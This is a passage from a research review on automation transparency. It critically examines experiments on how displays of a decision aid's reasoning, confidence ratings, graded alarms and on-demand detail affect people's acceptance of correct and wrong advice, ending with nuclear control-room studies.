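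The effect of risk may also depend on the task. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of incentive with 73 students, telling them that mistakes on high-risk missions would cost them more of their bonus. Risk made no difference to how much wrong advice they rejected, how accurate they were or how long they took. The researchers doubted that the students had seen little risk, because the same method had worked before. Risk may have made no difference because these students had no calculator, so taking a risk more seriously did not give them a better way to check the advice.

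### A second task, unreliable advice and time pressure

The later experiments gave more favourable results. In 2023, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft tested whether transparency still helps people who are also doing a second task without automation. Tatasciore and Loft studied time pressure in 2024, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. In both experiments, greater transparency raised participants' d′ but also made them more inclined to accept the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues note that the gain came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice.

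The second task and the shorter time limits both made participants use the advice less accurately, and greater transparency did not make up for either loss. If the display helped mainly by saving participants mental arithmetic, it should have helped most when they had the least time or attention to spare. Perhaps people under pressure read less of the display and so benefited less from it.

Between these two experiments, the group studied the reliability of the advice. The theories of supervisory monitoring mentioned earlier imply that people will miss the rare mistakes of a reliable aid and may reject correct advice from an unreliable one. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether transparency would reduce both problems.

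Researchers randomly assigned 193 students and members of the public to four groups. The Recommender was reliable on 65% of the 120 missions for two groups and on 90% for the other two. It counted as reliable on a mission if it recommended the right vehicle and made no mistakes in its calculations. At each level of reliability, one group had a medium-transparency display and the other a high-transparency display. The medium-transparency display labelled the vehicles better or poorer and showed the Recommender's final scores as bars. The high-transparency display added the symbols and sums behind those scores.

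Participants had to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so Gegoff and colleagues could distinguish those who accepted good advice for good reasons from those who just accepted it. A response counted as a hit only if both answers were right.

People with the high display had a hit rate of 94%, compared with 88% for people with the medium display. They also made correct decisions faster (13.5 seconds against 18.0) and reported lower workload (53.0 against 57.6 on the 100-point NASA-TLX) and higher usability. The two groups did not differ in their trust in the Recommender or their confidence in correct decisions. Trust was higher for the more reliable Recommender, averaging 3.14 out of 5 against 2.30 for the less reliable one, although nobody told participants the exact reliability figures.

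With the medium-transparency display, the less reliable Recommender led to a hit rate about one standard deviation lower than the more reliable one did. With the high-transparency display, the hit rate did not differ significantly between the two. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency eliminated the extra disuse that comes with unreliable advice.

Their strict definition of a hit makes this less certain, because a participant who correctly accepted the recommended vehicle but did not notice a harmless mistake in the calculations failed to score one. The Recommender's information was flawed on 42 missions in the less reliable condition and on 12 in the other, so participants probably had more chances to fail this way in the less reliable condition. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people recognising harmless mistakes, which the high display made easier to see.

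The results for wrong advice are weaker. With the high display, participants rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. With the medium display, they rejected 67% of the more reliable Recommender's wrong recommendations, and reliability made no significant difference. The usual summary is that transparency reduces disuse of less reliable advice but not misuse of highly reliable advice. More precisely, participants caught about two-thirds of the more reliable Recommender's mistakes with either display, and the high display may have helped them catch more of the less reliable one's.

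This pattern would fit the theory that people examine an aid's reasons only when they expect to find something, but the evidence is not strong. The test of whether reliability changed the effect of transparency on correct rejections was not significant (p = 0.12). Gegoff and colleagues give a p-value of 0.02 for the gap between 76% and 65%, but it appears to be one-tailed, which means it counts differences in only one direction. The usual two-tailed value would be about 0.04. Each participant in the more reliable condition also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so individual rates were very imprecise.

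Earlier experiments are inconclusive. Gegoff and colleagues describe one by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass in which participants worked with a simulated swarm of vehicles and received advice that was 70% or 90% reliable. Transparency improved accuracy and trust to a similar extent at both levels.

### Differences between people

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared people by attention control capacity, the ability to stay focused on what matters for a task and ignore the rest. Participants received the Recommender's advice with no, medium or high transparency. Those with higher capacity used the advice more accurately with more transparency, but those with lower capacity did not.

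This could explain some of the disagreement between experiments, since the average effect would depend on who took part. It also matters for training and selecting operators, because a display may help only the people who are already best at the task. But researchers cannot assign people's level of attention control, and those who score well on tests of it may benefit because they also learn faster or try harder.

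Practice appears to matter as well. In the second of two experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues reported in 2025, 88 students completed three blocks of 50 missions each. In the first block, students with the high display told right advice from wrong no better than those with the low display, and decided no faster. In the last block, they were better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ was higher by 0.6 standard deviations) and decided faster. Everyone improved with practice, but an experiment with a short session could easily miss the advantage of the high display.

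### The pooled analysis

The two 2025 experiments mainly tested adaptable transparency, which lets the operator choose case by case whether to see the fuller display. Both also compared the ordinary low- and high-transparency displays, and the results were weaker than the researchers expected. Based on their earlier work, they had planned for an effect on accuracy of about 0.43 standard deviations.

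In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 92% of correct recommendations with the high display and 88% with the low display (p < 0.001). The high display also increased their bias towards accepting advice (c was −0.48, compared with −0.30 for the low display), but their ability to tell correct from wrong advice (d′) did not differ. They rejected wrong advice least often with the high display and most often with the low display, although these differences were not significant (p = 0.09).

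Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that two features of this experiment had reduced the benefit of the high display. Participants had six seconds to study the mission before the advice appeared, so they may have needed the display less. The low and high displays also alternated unpredictably within a block, which may have kept people from developing a routine for using the high display. The second experiment removed the preview and gave each display its own block. Students again accepted more correct advice with the high display and were also faster, but the overall test for d′ fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

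The researchers then combined these two experiments with four earlier ones from the group. They averaged the differences between the high and low displays across the experiments, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. This random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between experiments. The table shows the direction of the pooled results.

| Measure | With the high display |
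|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | More |
| Wrong advice rejected | No significant change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Leaning towards accepting | Stronger |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability ratings | Higher |

The analysis of decision time leaves out the time-pressure experiment because the researchers set the time limits. The analyses of workload, trust and usability leave out the first 2025 experiment because participants rated both displays together.

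Pooling was useful because it stopped the group from treating its two weak results as either a failure of transparency or an accident. It also put them on record, and the researchers explicitly argue for publishing null results. But the choice of experiments favours transparency. In all four earlier experiments in the pool, d′ was higher with the fuller display. The pool therefore excludes Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment, which had the opposite result, and probably Loft and colleagues' experiment, in which transparency did not make decisions more accurate. The pooled figures describe the later versions of the task and display, and would probably be less favourable if they included the first two experiments.

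The result for wrong advice is also less precise than the others, because each student in the 2025 experiments saw only about ten wrong recommendations with each display, compared with about 40 correct ones. Based on the pooled analysis, a large improvement in correct rejections is unlikely, but a gain of a few percentage points is still possible.

The stronger leaning towards acceptance need not be a mistake when most of the advice is correct. Even with the high display, the students in the first 2025 experiment accepted advice less readily than they should have to minimise errors. Over 100 missions, a four-point rise in the hit rate prevents about three needless rejections, while a five-point fall in the correct rejection rate would add one wrong acceptance. The net effect is beneficial unless accepting wrong advice does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice,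 which it easily could in military work.

### Why people do not catch more errors

Tatasciore and colleagues think participants could make better use of the fuller display to verify the advice. They cite Mosier and Skitka's account of automation bias, in which people use an aid's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. On this explanation, participants see a table and three graphs that agree with the recommendation and take them as support. They do not compare the table and graphs with the map, which is the only way to find out whether they are right.

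An experiment in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) also supports this explanation. It separated the recommendation from the additional information, so some participants received the information without being told which vehicle to choose. The researchers expected the information to help these participants most, since they had to work out the answer themselves. The results suggested that people examined the information more closely without a recommendation, but that it improved their decisions only when they also had one.

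If people were using the information to solve the problem, it should also have helped them when they had no recommendation. The result makes more sense if they mostly used it to decide whether to accept the Recommender's advice. The reduced use of the calculator in Loft and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, as do the faster decisions.

Deference alone would not have raised d′, however, so people must have learned something from the display when the Recommender was right. The display may have corrected their own mistakes. For example, a participant who forgot to count the storm might conclude that the Recommender had chosen the wrong vehicle, then see the storm symbol and the adjusted score on the fuel graph, realise her mistake and accept the advice.

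When the Recommender leaves out the storm, the only sign of the mistake on the graph is a missing symbol. Even a careful participant could overlook this if she checks each symbol on the graph against the map, because they will all match. To discover the omission, she has to start from the map and look for what is missing from the graph. A miscalculation should be easier to catch, because the right and wrong amounts are both on screen. Comparing how often people detect omissions and miscalculations would help show whether they fail to check or check in the wrong direction.

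Gegoff and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they could not tell from their data how thoroughly participants had checked the advice. People who accepted a wrong recommendation may have ignored the graphs or misunderstood them. The difference matters for design because a clearer graph would help someone who misunderstands it but do little for someone who never looks at it. The researchers suggested tracking eye movements, or covering parts of the display so that participants must uncover what they want to read.

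### Raw data beside a snowfall forecast

Outside the Australian group, Short (2026) tested the same question with a quite different kind of transparency in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University supervised by Jessica Witt and Christopher Wickens. Students decided whether a school should close because of snow, given the rule that it should close if at least six inches fell. An automated forecast predicted the snowfall, and following it led to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others.

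Each student judged ten forecasts with raw data and ten without. The raw data were icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map showing the storm's position and the wind direction. Unlike the Australian graphs, they did not show how the forecaster had reached its conclusion, so students had to interpret the evidence themselves.

Short ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 students. In the first, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as might happen if the weather turned out differently, so the data could not help anyone catch an error. Students with the raw data followed the forecast about as often as before but made fewer correct decisions. In the second experiment, the raw data agreed with the snow that eventually fell, so a student who understood them could detect a bad forecast. Students followed the forecast less often, but their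 decisions were no more accurate.

People tend to agree with the aid more when they see its finished calculations, as in the Australian experiments. Short's students instead saw evidence they could interpret independently, and in the second experiment they disagreed with the aid more. However, they did not disagree at the right times, and several said the icons confused them.

Short expected transparency to matter more when the forecast was less reliable, citing Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment as evidence that transparency reduces the effect of reliability on trust. Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency reduced the effect of reliability on hit rates, but it made no difference to trust. Short did find the effect on trust, but only in the second experiment and only in the rating that students gave after each block, which transparency raised when the forecast was 70% reliable.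 The effect of the raw data on accuracy, or on whether students followed the forecast, did not depend significantly on reliability in either experiment. Short's conclusion that transparency only complicates decisions when automation is highly reliable goes further than these results support.

Students saw only ten forecasts in each condition, so they had at most three errors to catch. Some of the apparent effect of transparency may come from the forecasts themselves, because each block had its own fixed set and the sets were not equally difficult. Students were least likely to follow the forecast or decide correctly when it was close to the threshold. With the 70% reliable forecaster, two of the ten forecasts in the block with raw data were for exactly six inches, compared with one in the block without.

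High trust and usability ratings are weak evidence that a transparent system helps people, as Short's survey illustrates. About 78% of students in the first experiment and 84% in the second preferred the forecasts with raw data. More than half in each experiment thought those forecasts were more accurate, although the two kinds were equally reliable and the raw data had not improved the students' own decisions.

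### Student participants and a shared task

The Australian experiments all used novices, mostly about 20 years old, who learned an artificial task in two or three hours, so the results may not apply to real operators. Tatasciore and colleagues note that the students in the 2025 experiments were still improving when the sessions ended. Real operators know their vehicles, have other duties and may be able to adjust a plan instead of choosing between two. They may also know which conditions an aid tends to misjudge, so they could benefit more from seeing its reasoning than students do, or need it less.

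Some features of the task made errors easier to catch than they would be in the field. The information needed to judge the advice was all on one screen and always correct. In the 2023 and 2025 experiments, participants also learned after each mission whether the Recommender had been right, whereas an operator may never find out that she accepted a poor plan. The Recommender made mistakes on at least one mission in ten, often enough to give people a reason to check. Transparency did not improve correct rejections even under these conditions, which is a bad sign for settings where errors are rarer and harder to see. However, students playing for a bonus of at most 30 Australian dollars had less reason to be careful than a crew responsible for lives.

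Loft's group repeated one task, so they could change one feature at a time, such as reliability or the time limit, and compare the results with earlier ones. The Army researchers found different results with a robot, a planner and a convoy, and could not tell whether the displays or the tasks were responsible. In the Loft experiments, greater transparency helped people accept correct advice but did not help them catch more wrong advice. Both results recurred often enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

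But the repeated experiments kept the same design choices. The later displays put the Recommender's conclusions in the most noticeable places, with a green outline around the winning bar, and nothing on them draws attention to a condition that the Recommender has left out. A display that listed the conditions on each route and marked those missing from the calculation might lead people to reject more wrong advice. Repeating the comparison of the existing displays cannot show whether it would.

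## Confidence ratings, optional detail and prompts to check

The graphs in the Australian task look much the same whether the Recommender is right or wrong, so they give participants little indication of when to look harder. Researchers have tried to help by showing how confident the automation is in each recommendation, letting people call up extra detail when they want it, and prompting them to check. All of these should work by changing the expected value of checking. That value rises when the advice is more likely to be wrong, a mistake would do more harm, or a check is more likely to find the mistake. It falls when checking takes more effort.

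### An icing aid for pilots

Ice can make an aircraft stall, and the crew may have little time to respond. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions, 18 of them with a decision aid. Pilots with the aid handled the ice better than those without it when its information was accurate, but worse when the information was wrong. The harm from wrong information was greater when the aid issued commands instead of describing the problem.

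McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use such an aid better if they knew how much to trust it each time. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70% according to Price's (2012) Clemson University doctoral dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other half saw the aid's confidence in its current advice and on the previous four trials.

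The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability made twice as many errors on the main task and followed wrong advice more often, especially when they were busy.

Pilots could benefit from the ratings without checking the advice, so these results do not show that the ratings made them check it more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high and in only 25% when it was low. Pilots commonly reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice.

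Suppose that every case had either high or low confidence. For the aid to be right 70% of the time, about 70 cases in 100 would need to be high-confidence. A pilot who followed all the advice would be right in 70 cases, while one who followed the high-confidence advice and rejected the rest would be right in about 85, provided that rejecting wrong advice led to the correct response. The real display also had a middle category, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a pilot could gain from the ratings by following a simple rule. A pilot using this rule would also reject the quarter of low-confidence advice that was correct.

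The experiment also tested whether the confidence display took up attention. Pilots had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter took the lack of a difference as a sign that the display added no burden. Price correctly objects that a test everyone fails cannot show a difference in either direction. The experiment provides good evidence that the ratings improved the pilots' flying, but almost none about workload.

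### Graded alarms and graded advice

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Designers usually set it to sound at slight signs of trouble so that it misses nothing, and operators learn to ignore it because most of the alarms are false. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, separates probable trouble from possible trouble, for example with a red alarm and a yellow warning.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared an on/off alarm system with a graded one while participants also worked on another task. Only 43% of the on/off alarms were genuine, and participants responded to about 70% of them. With the graded system, 88% of the red alarms and 29% of the yellow warnings were genuine, and participants responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. They trusted the graded system more and did better at both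 tasks when using it.

In some conditions, participants could check an alert against the raw data, which improved their responses to both the on/off and the graded alarm. Checking harmed their performance on the other task only with the on/off alarm, because with the graded alarm they could use the ratings to decide which alerts were worth checking. This difference is the best evidence that a rating can direct people's attention as well as change their willingness to agree with an alert.

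*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment that showed a limit to the benefit. The 44 participants, all master's students, placed chemical orders while an alarm system monitored 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. Each version of the system flagged 68 containers. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one, with no other information about it.

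With the on/off alarm, participants repaired 38 of the 68 containers. With a three-stage system, they repaired all 16 that had a red alarm and 12 of the 52 that had a yellow warning. They made fewer needless repairs but missed about as many faults. They ignored more alerts with the three-stage system, but each ignored alert was less likely to signal a real fault. If participants chose at random which alerts to ignore, the percentages of genuine alerts imply that the 30 ignored on/off alarms included about 13 real faults and the 40 ignored yellow warnings included about 12.

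A four-stage system reduced errors further, but its users responded to only 1 of the 34 alerts in the lowest category. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspect that users treated the system as an on/off alarm with a stricter threshold.

Graded advice has helped less when people also have evidence of their own. Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley asked participants to judge, with help from an automated aid, whether an image had more blue or orange dots. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), the aid was right 93% of the time. In some conditions it only named a colour, and in others it also rated the strength of the evidence. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), they expressed the aid's certainty as odds, such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage.

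Tatasciore and colleagues report that none of these formats improved people's use of the aid. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* describes similar experiments. The 93% reliable aid improved people's judgements, but their performance was still closest to the predictions of some of the least efficient statistical models of how two judges could combine their views. People might have given the aid's advice about the same weight whatever its confidence rating, in which case the rating would not have helped them.

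A confidence rating can also make people agree with an aid more often when they should not. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students a simulated radar image for one second, followed by an aid's confidence that the image contained an enemy target. The ratings were accurate, so a target was present in 75% of the images rated 75%. Students therefore had good reason to report targets more often when confidence was higher, but they also made more false reports. When the images were clear, they wrongly reported a target in 63% of the empty images rated 75%, compared with 26% of those rated 25%.

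Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete, although both versions worked identically. The label made no difference when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50%, students with the "expert" version made false reports on 68% of empty images, compared with 58% for the others.

Price had participants choose prescription drug plans, a task without immediate danger, with help from a decision aid. She showed the aid's confidence as numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, words or faces with different expressions. None of these displays improved trust or performance over having no display, and Price doubted that people were using the ratings at all. She also criticised earlier studies for not comparing confidence displays with a group that saw none.

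### Confidence beside the Recommender's reasons

Confidence ratings and transparency might work better together. A low rating can prompt an operator to check the automation's advice, and a display of its reasoning can help her do so. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the vehicle task. They expected that people would reject more wrong advice when the Recommender's confidence rating was low, and that the high-transparency display would help most on those missions.

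The 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with the low-transparency display and half with the high-transparency display, and had up to 25 seconds for each mission. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a rating of "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told them that these ratings meant the Recommender was right 90% and 60% of the time, which was accurate. The other 64 saw no ratings. The table gives the averages for each group.

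| Ratings and display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Decision time (seconds) | Workload (1 to 10) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings, low | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 | 4.56 | 2.29 |
| No ratings, high | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 | 4.31 | 2.58 |
| Ratings, low | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 11.4 | 4.48 | 2.52 |
| Ratings, high | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 10.7 | 4.17 | 2.62 |

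As in the group's other experiments, the high-transparency display helped students accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. The ratings did not significantly change any measure in the table. The high-transparency display improved the hit rate slightly less with ratings than without (p = 0.05), and the researchers found no other sign that ratings changed the effect of transparency.

The students used the ratings. When the Recommender was somewhat confident rather than highly confident, they took longer on average to make a correct decision (12.0 seconds against 10.3), reported higher workload (4.47 against 4.18) and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. The next table shows their decisions by rating. The accuracy figures come from the group averages, and the last column shows how accurate someone would be if they accepted all the advice.

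| Display and rating | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | c | Accuracy | Accuracy if accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low display, somewhat confident | 85% | 74% | −0.17 | 81% | 60% |
| Low display, highly confident | 89% | 62% | −0.48 | 86% | 90% |
| High display, somewhat confident | 89% | 75% | −0.29 | 83% | 60% |
| High display, highly confident | 93% | 67% | −0.57 | 90% | 90% |

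On missions with a low rating, students rejected 75% of wrong advice with the high display and 74% without it. The display should have helped them catch more mistakes if the low rating had led them to study the Recommender's reasoning. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two ratings (d′ was 1.87 for somewhat confident and 1.80 for highly confident, p = 0.29). Students were more willing to accept advice when the rating was high, but the ratings did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

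Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the difference from the icing experiment to how often low-confidence advice was right. The table below gives the best response to each rating for someone who has no other evidence and is harmed equally by both kinds of mistake. That person should accept advice that is right more than half the time.

| System | Higher rating: how often right | Lower rating: how often right | Best response to the lower rating |
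|---|---|---|---|
| Icing aid | 89% | 25% | Reject |
| Three-stage alarm | 88% | 29% | Ignore |
| Recommender | 90% | 60% | Accept |

Pilots and alarm operators could therefore improve their decisions using the ratings alone. In the vehicle task, a student who rejected all the "somewhat confident" advice would have seen her accuracy fall from 75% to 65%. The rating could help her only if she combined it with her own judgement of the mission, requiring stronger evidence to accept low-confidence advice than high-confidence advice.

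Signal detection theory shows how far she should have moved. According to *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the 2025 paper *Leaving money on the table*, the ideal response bias when both mistakes cost the same is

c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where, for advice, p is the probability that it is correct. For a student with a d′ of 1.8, c* is about −0.2 at 60% and −1.2 at 90%, a difference of 1.0. The actual difference was about 0.3 with either display. If wrong acceptances cost more than wrong rejections, both ideal values move up by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Whatever the costs, the students adjusted by only about a third of what the ratings justified.

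Participants were mostly too cautious when confidence was high. With the low display, they rejected about five of the 45 correct recommendations and caught about three of the five wrong ones, so they would have done better to accept all the highly confident advice. *Leaving money on the table* tested 127 people with diagnostic aids and similarly found that they consistently used the aids less well than they could have.

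Even perfect use of the ratings would have raised accuracy only from about 85% to 87% for a student with a d′ of 1.8, and raised the d′ measured over all missions by about 0.2. The experiment was not precise enough to detect a gain that small. Only one group received ratings, so differences between individuals added noise to the comparison, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ratings on d′ runs from about −0.3 to +0.3. The comparison therefore does not prove that confidence ratings are useless. The stronger evidence against them is that the students' behaviour changed little between one rating and the other, and that students with the high display caught no more mistakes when the rating was low.

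The test also treated accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as equally harmful, which makes these ratings look less useful than they could be in practice. If accepting wrong advice did three times as much harm, a person with no other evidence should accept advice only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. That would mean following the highly confident advice and rejecting the rest, as the pilots did with the icing aid.

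The ratings did not lead people to check properly because a check had a low expected value, even when the rating was low. The largest possible bonus was 30 Australian dollars for 200 missions, or 15 cents a mission if the researchers spread it evenly. A low rating meant a 40% chance of a mistake, against 10% for a high one, so a check that always found the mistake would have earned 6 cents on average with a low rating and 1.5 cents with a high one. The check would have taken the same effort in both cases, and rejecting slightly more advice was an easier way to respond to a low rating.

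The ratings also did not show operators what to check. The researchers assigned them at random to correct and wrong recommendations, in fixed proportions, so "somewhat confident" had no connection with the conditions on the map. Automation in the field may have low confidence for a reason that an operator can investigate, such as a failed sensor or a gap in the weather data. Displaying the reason with the rating might make checking more productive. Mercado and colleagues' statements of uncertainty, such as the one about fog and vehicle speed, come closer to this, and they helped people reject more wrong advice.

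Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may depend more on ratings when a second task leaves them less time to verify advice, as in the alarm experiments. This is plausible, but the alarm systems also gave some ratings low enough to justify ignoring an alert, so the second task may not explain the difference. The researchers also warn that a confidence rating is itself automated and can be wrong. If the Recommender has no data on a storm, it may give a high confidence rating to advice that ignores the storm, and a student who has learned to accept advice with a high rating will be least likely to check it.

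### Detail on request

In experiments published in 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues tested another way to focus attention, adaptable transparency, which lets people choose whether to see more information. They reasoned that people who ask for information expect it to be useful and are therefore more likely to read it thoroughly. Having the choice might also spare people the extra reading on missions they already understood.

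In the first experiment, students used the six-second preview to rate each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10, then chose the low- or high-transparency display. The Recommender's advice appeared after they chose. In the second experiment, the advice appeared at once with the low-transparency display, and students could click a button at any time to see more. In both experiments, the high-transparency display appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. The researchers designed it this way because students in a pilot study had been more reluctant to choose it than expected.

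| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which students chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

The students tended to choose the fuller display on harder missions. The missions on which they chose it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. In the second experiment, 63% of those who used the fuller display at least once said that they had chosen it according to difficulty, for example when several conditions affected the vehicles or the weights were close. Risk mattered less than difficulty. In the first experiment, students chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

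Letting students choose the display did not make them more accurate. In the first experiment, students who could choose accepted 91% of correct advice, about as much as with the fixed high display and more than with the fixed low one. Results were similar in the second experiment. Students who could choose were no better at telling right advice from wrong in either experiment, and they did not reject more wrong advice. They were not significantly faster than with either fixed display.

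Students in the first experiment rated their workload higher in the block with a choice than in the block without one (p = 0.02), even though the block with a choice had half as many missions. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that making the choice took effort. In the second experiment, where students rated their workload after every mission, workload did not differ significantly between displays. Students trusted the Recommender more when they could choose than with the low display (p = 0.03), but no more than with the high display.

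Students who could choose had the same information available as those with the fixed high display, so they could do better only if choosing made them read more closely, which it apparently did not. Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the low selection rates to people's preference for spending as little effort as possible. They also suggest that students may have misjudged difficulty or their own ability. The researchers could not settle this by comparing accuracy on missions with and without the fuller display, because students chose it for the harder missions.

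Another possible explanation is that a mission's difficulty is a poor guide to whether the Recommender has made a mistake. A mission seems difficult when people doubt that they could solve it themselves. Asking for the Recommender's reasoning then helps them follow the solution and accept correct advice, which is where having the choice led to better results than the low display. But the Recommender can also overlook a storm on a mission that seems easy, and students who are comfortable with a mission have little reason to ask for more detail. In the first experiment, they also had to decide whether to ask before they saw the advice, so they could not ask for the reasons behind a recommendation that looked odd. The second experiment removed that restriction, and people still did not catch more mistakes.

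Tatasciore and colleagues propose showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on their own past performance without the Recommender. This could help them judge when to seek help, but it would not show them when the Recommender needs correcting. A confidence rating is more relevant to that decision.

They also discuss an earlier experiment with unmanned vehicles that had a more encouraging result. Some participants could request extra information, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. The first group requested it on 68% of trials. They decided faster than the second group, trusted the system more, and were about as accurate.

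The two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem. Being able to choose did not make decisions more accurate in either. The earlier experiment compared choosing with a compulsory sequence, which takes time to step through, so skipping part of it would save time even if people read no more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues compared choosing with a display that showed everything at once. Being able to skip screens may well help an operator who would otherwise have to click through them, but it offers little to one who can already see the reasons on her screen.

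### Prompts to check carefully

Another approach is to step in only when a person seems to trust the automation too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, argue that researchers have often studied displays that are always transparent but paid less attention to detecting and correcting poorly calibrated trust. A message that appears only when needed would be harder to ignore than a permanent part of the display.

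*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such a message with missions like those in the other vehicle experiments. All participants used both the low- and the high-transparency displays. One group also received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. The high-transparency display again made decisions faster and more accurate, lowered workload, and raised trust and usability ratings. The feedback did not make decisions more accurate or the high-transparency display more useful.

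The result resembles the effect of a low confidence rating, which made people slower but no more discerning. Telling people to take more time helps only if they are short of time. In the 2024 experiment, students took about 11 seconds on average to make correct decisions and had 25 seconds available, so most probably did not miss mistakes for lack of time.

A general instruction to check also does little to make checking more worthwhile. It may remind participants that the advice could be wrong, but it does not identify which part to doubt, and comparing the map with three graphs takes as much work as before. If they check carefully and find nothing, as will often happen when the advice is mostly right, they learn that following the instruction is seldom worth the effort. They may also check in the wrong direction and so overlook a missing symbol.

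Higher stakes also give people a reason to check. They led people to reject more wrong advice in Loft and colleagues' 2021 study, which supplied a calculator, but not in the 2025 experiment, which had no calculator. A reason to check may do little good unless people are also likely to find the mistake when they check.

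## Licensed crews in a nuclear control-room simulator

Much of the automation in a nuclear plant consists of devices that open valves, hold pressures steady and block unsafe actions without advising the control-room crew, who see mostly the results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole plant. The experiments tested transparency for these devices and for an agent that carries out operating procedures by itself. Transparency appeared to help with the devices, but the researchers could not repeat that result with the agent.

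The work comes from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, whose control-room laboratory is called HAMMLAB.

### Automation on individual components

The first two experiments covered five kinds of device. The definitions below follow *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), and the examples are hypothetical.

| Device | What it does | What a crew might see if the display hides it |
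|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Prevents an action in a safety-critical situation | A pump will not start and seems broken |
| Controller | Regulates a component, for example to hold a temperature or pressure | A tank's level looks normal although the tank is leaking |
| Limitation | Keeps a value within its operating limit | Power falls although nobody reduced it |
| Protection | Keeps a value within its safety limit | Equipment shuts down for no obvious reason |
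| Automatic program | Switches a group of components on or off in a set order | A valve closes, apparently by mistake |

When a tank leaks, its automatic controller lets in more water, so the level on the screen barely moves. If the crew can't see what the controller is doing, they may notice nothing until the inlet valve is fully open and the level drops. A display of the controller's activity would show much earlier that the valve was opening further than usual. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this among the ways highly automated plants can fail, since a working automatic system can hide a failing component.

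Experiments 1 and 2 are probably the two Halden experiments that Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002) reported in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*. Those experiments examined how operators handled two types of automation malfunction with two interfaces, one of which gave explicit information about the automation. If they are the same experiments, the researchers tested transparency where it could help most, because operators can hardly diagnose a faulty device when they cannot see what it is doing.

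Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that both experiments appear to validate the benefits of transparency for component automation. They suggest that transparency could be a powerful way to compensate for the harm from hidden automation.

When a pump will not start, a display can show the crew why by naming the active interlock. This is easier than helping people judge recommendations, which was the purpose of the Australian researchers' display. The crew has no recommendation to accept or reject, so the display cannot make them agree too readily, as reasons for a recommendation can.

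### An agent that starts up the plant

In Experiment 3, an agent took control of the plant to carry out procedures, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing. This seems to be the HAMMLAB experiment that Skraaning and colleagues date to 2009 and that the Halden researchers also described in talks.

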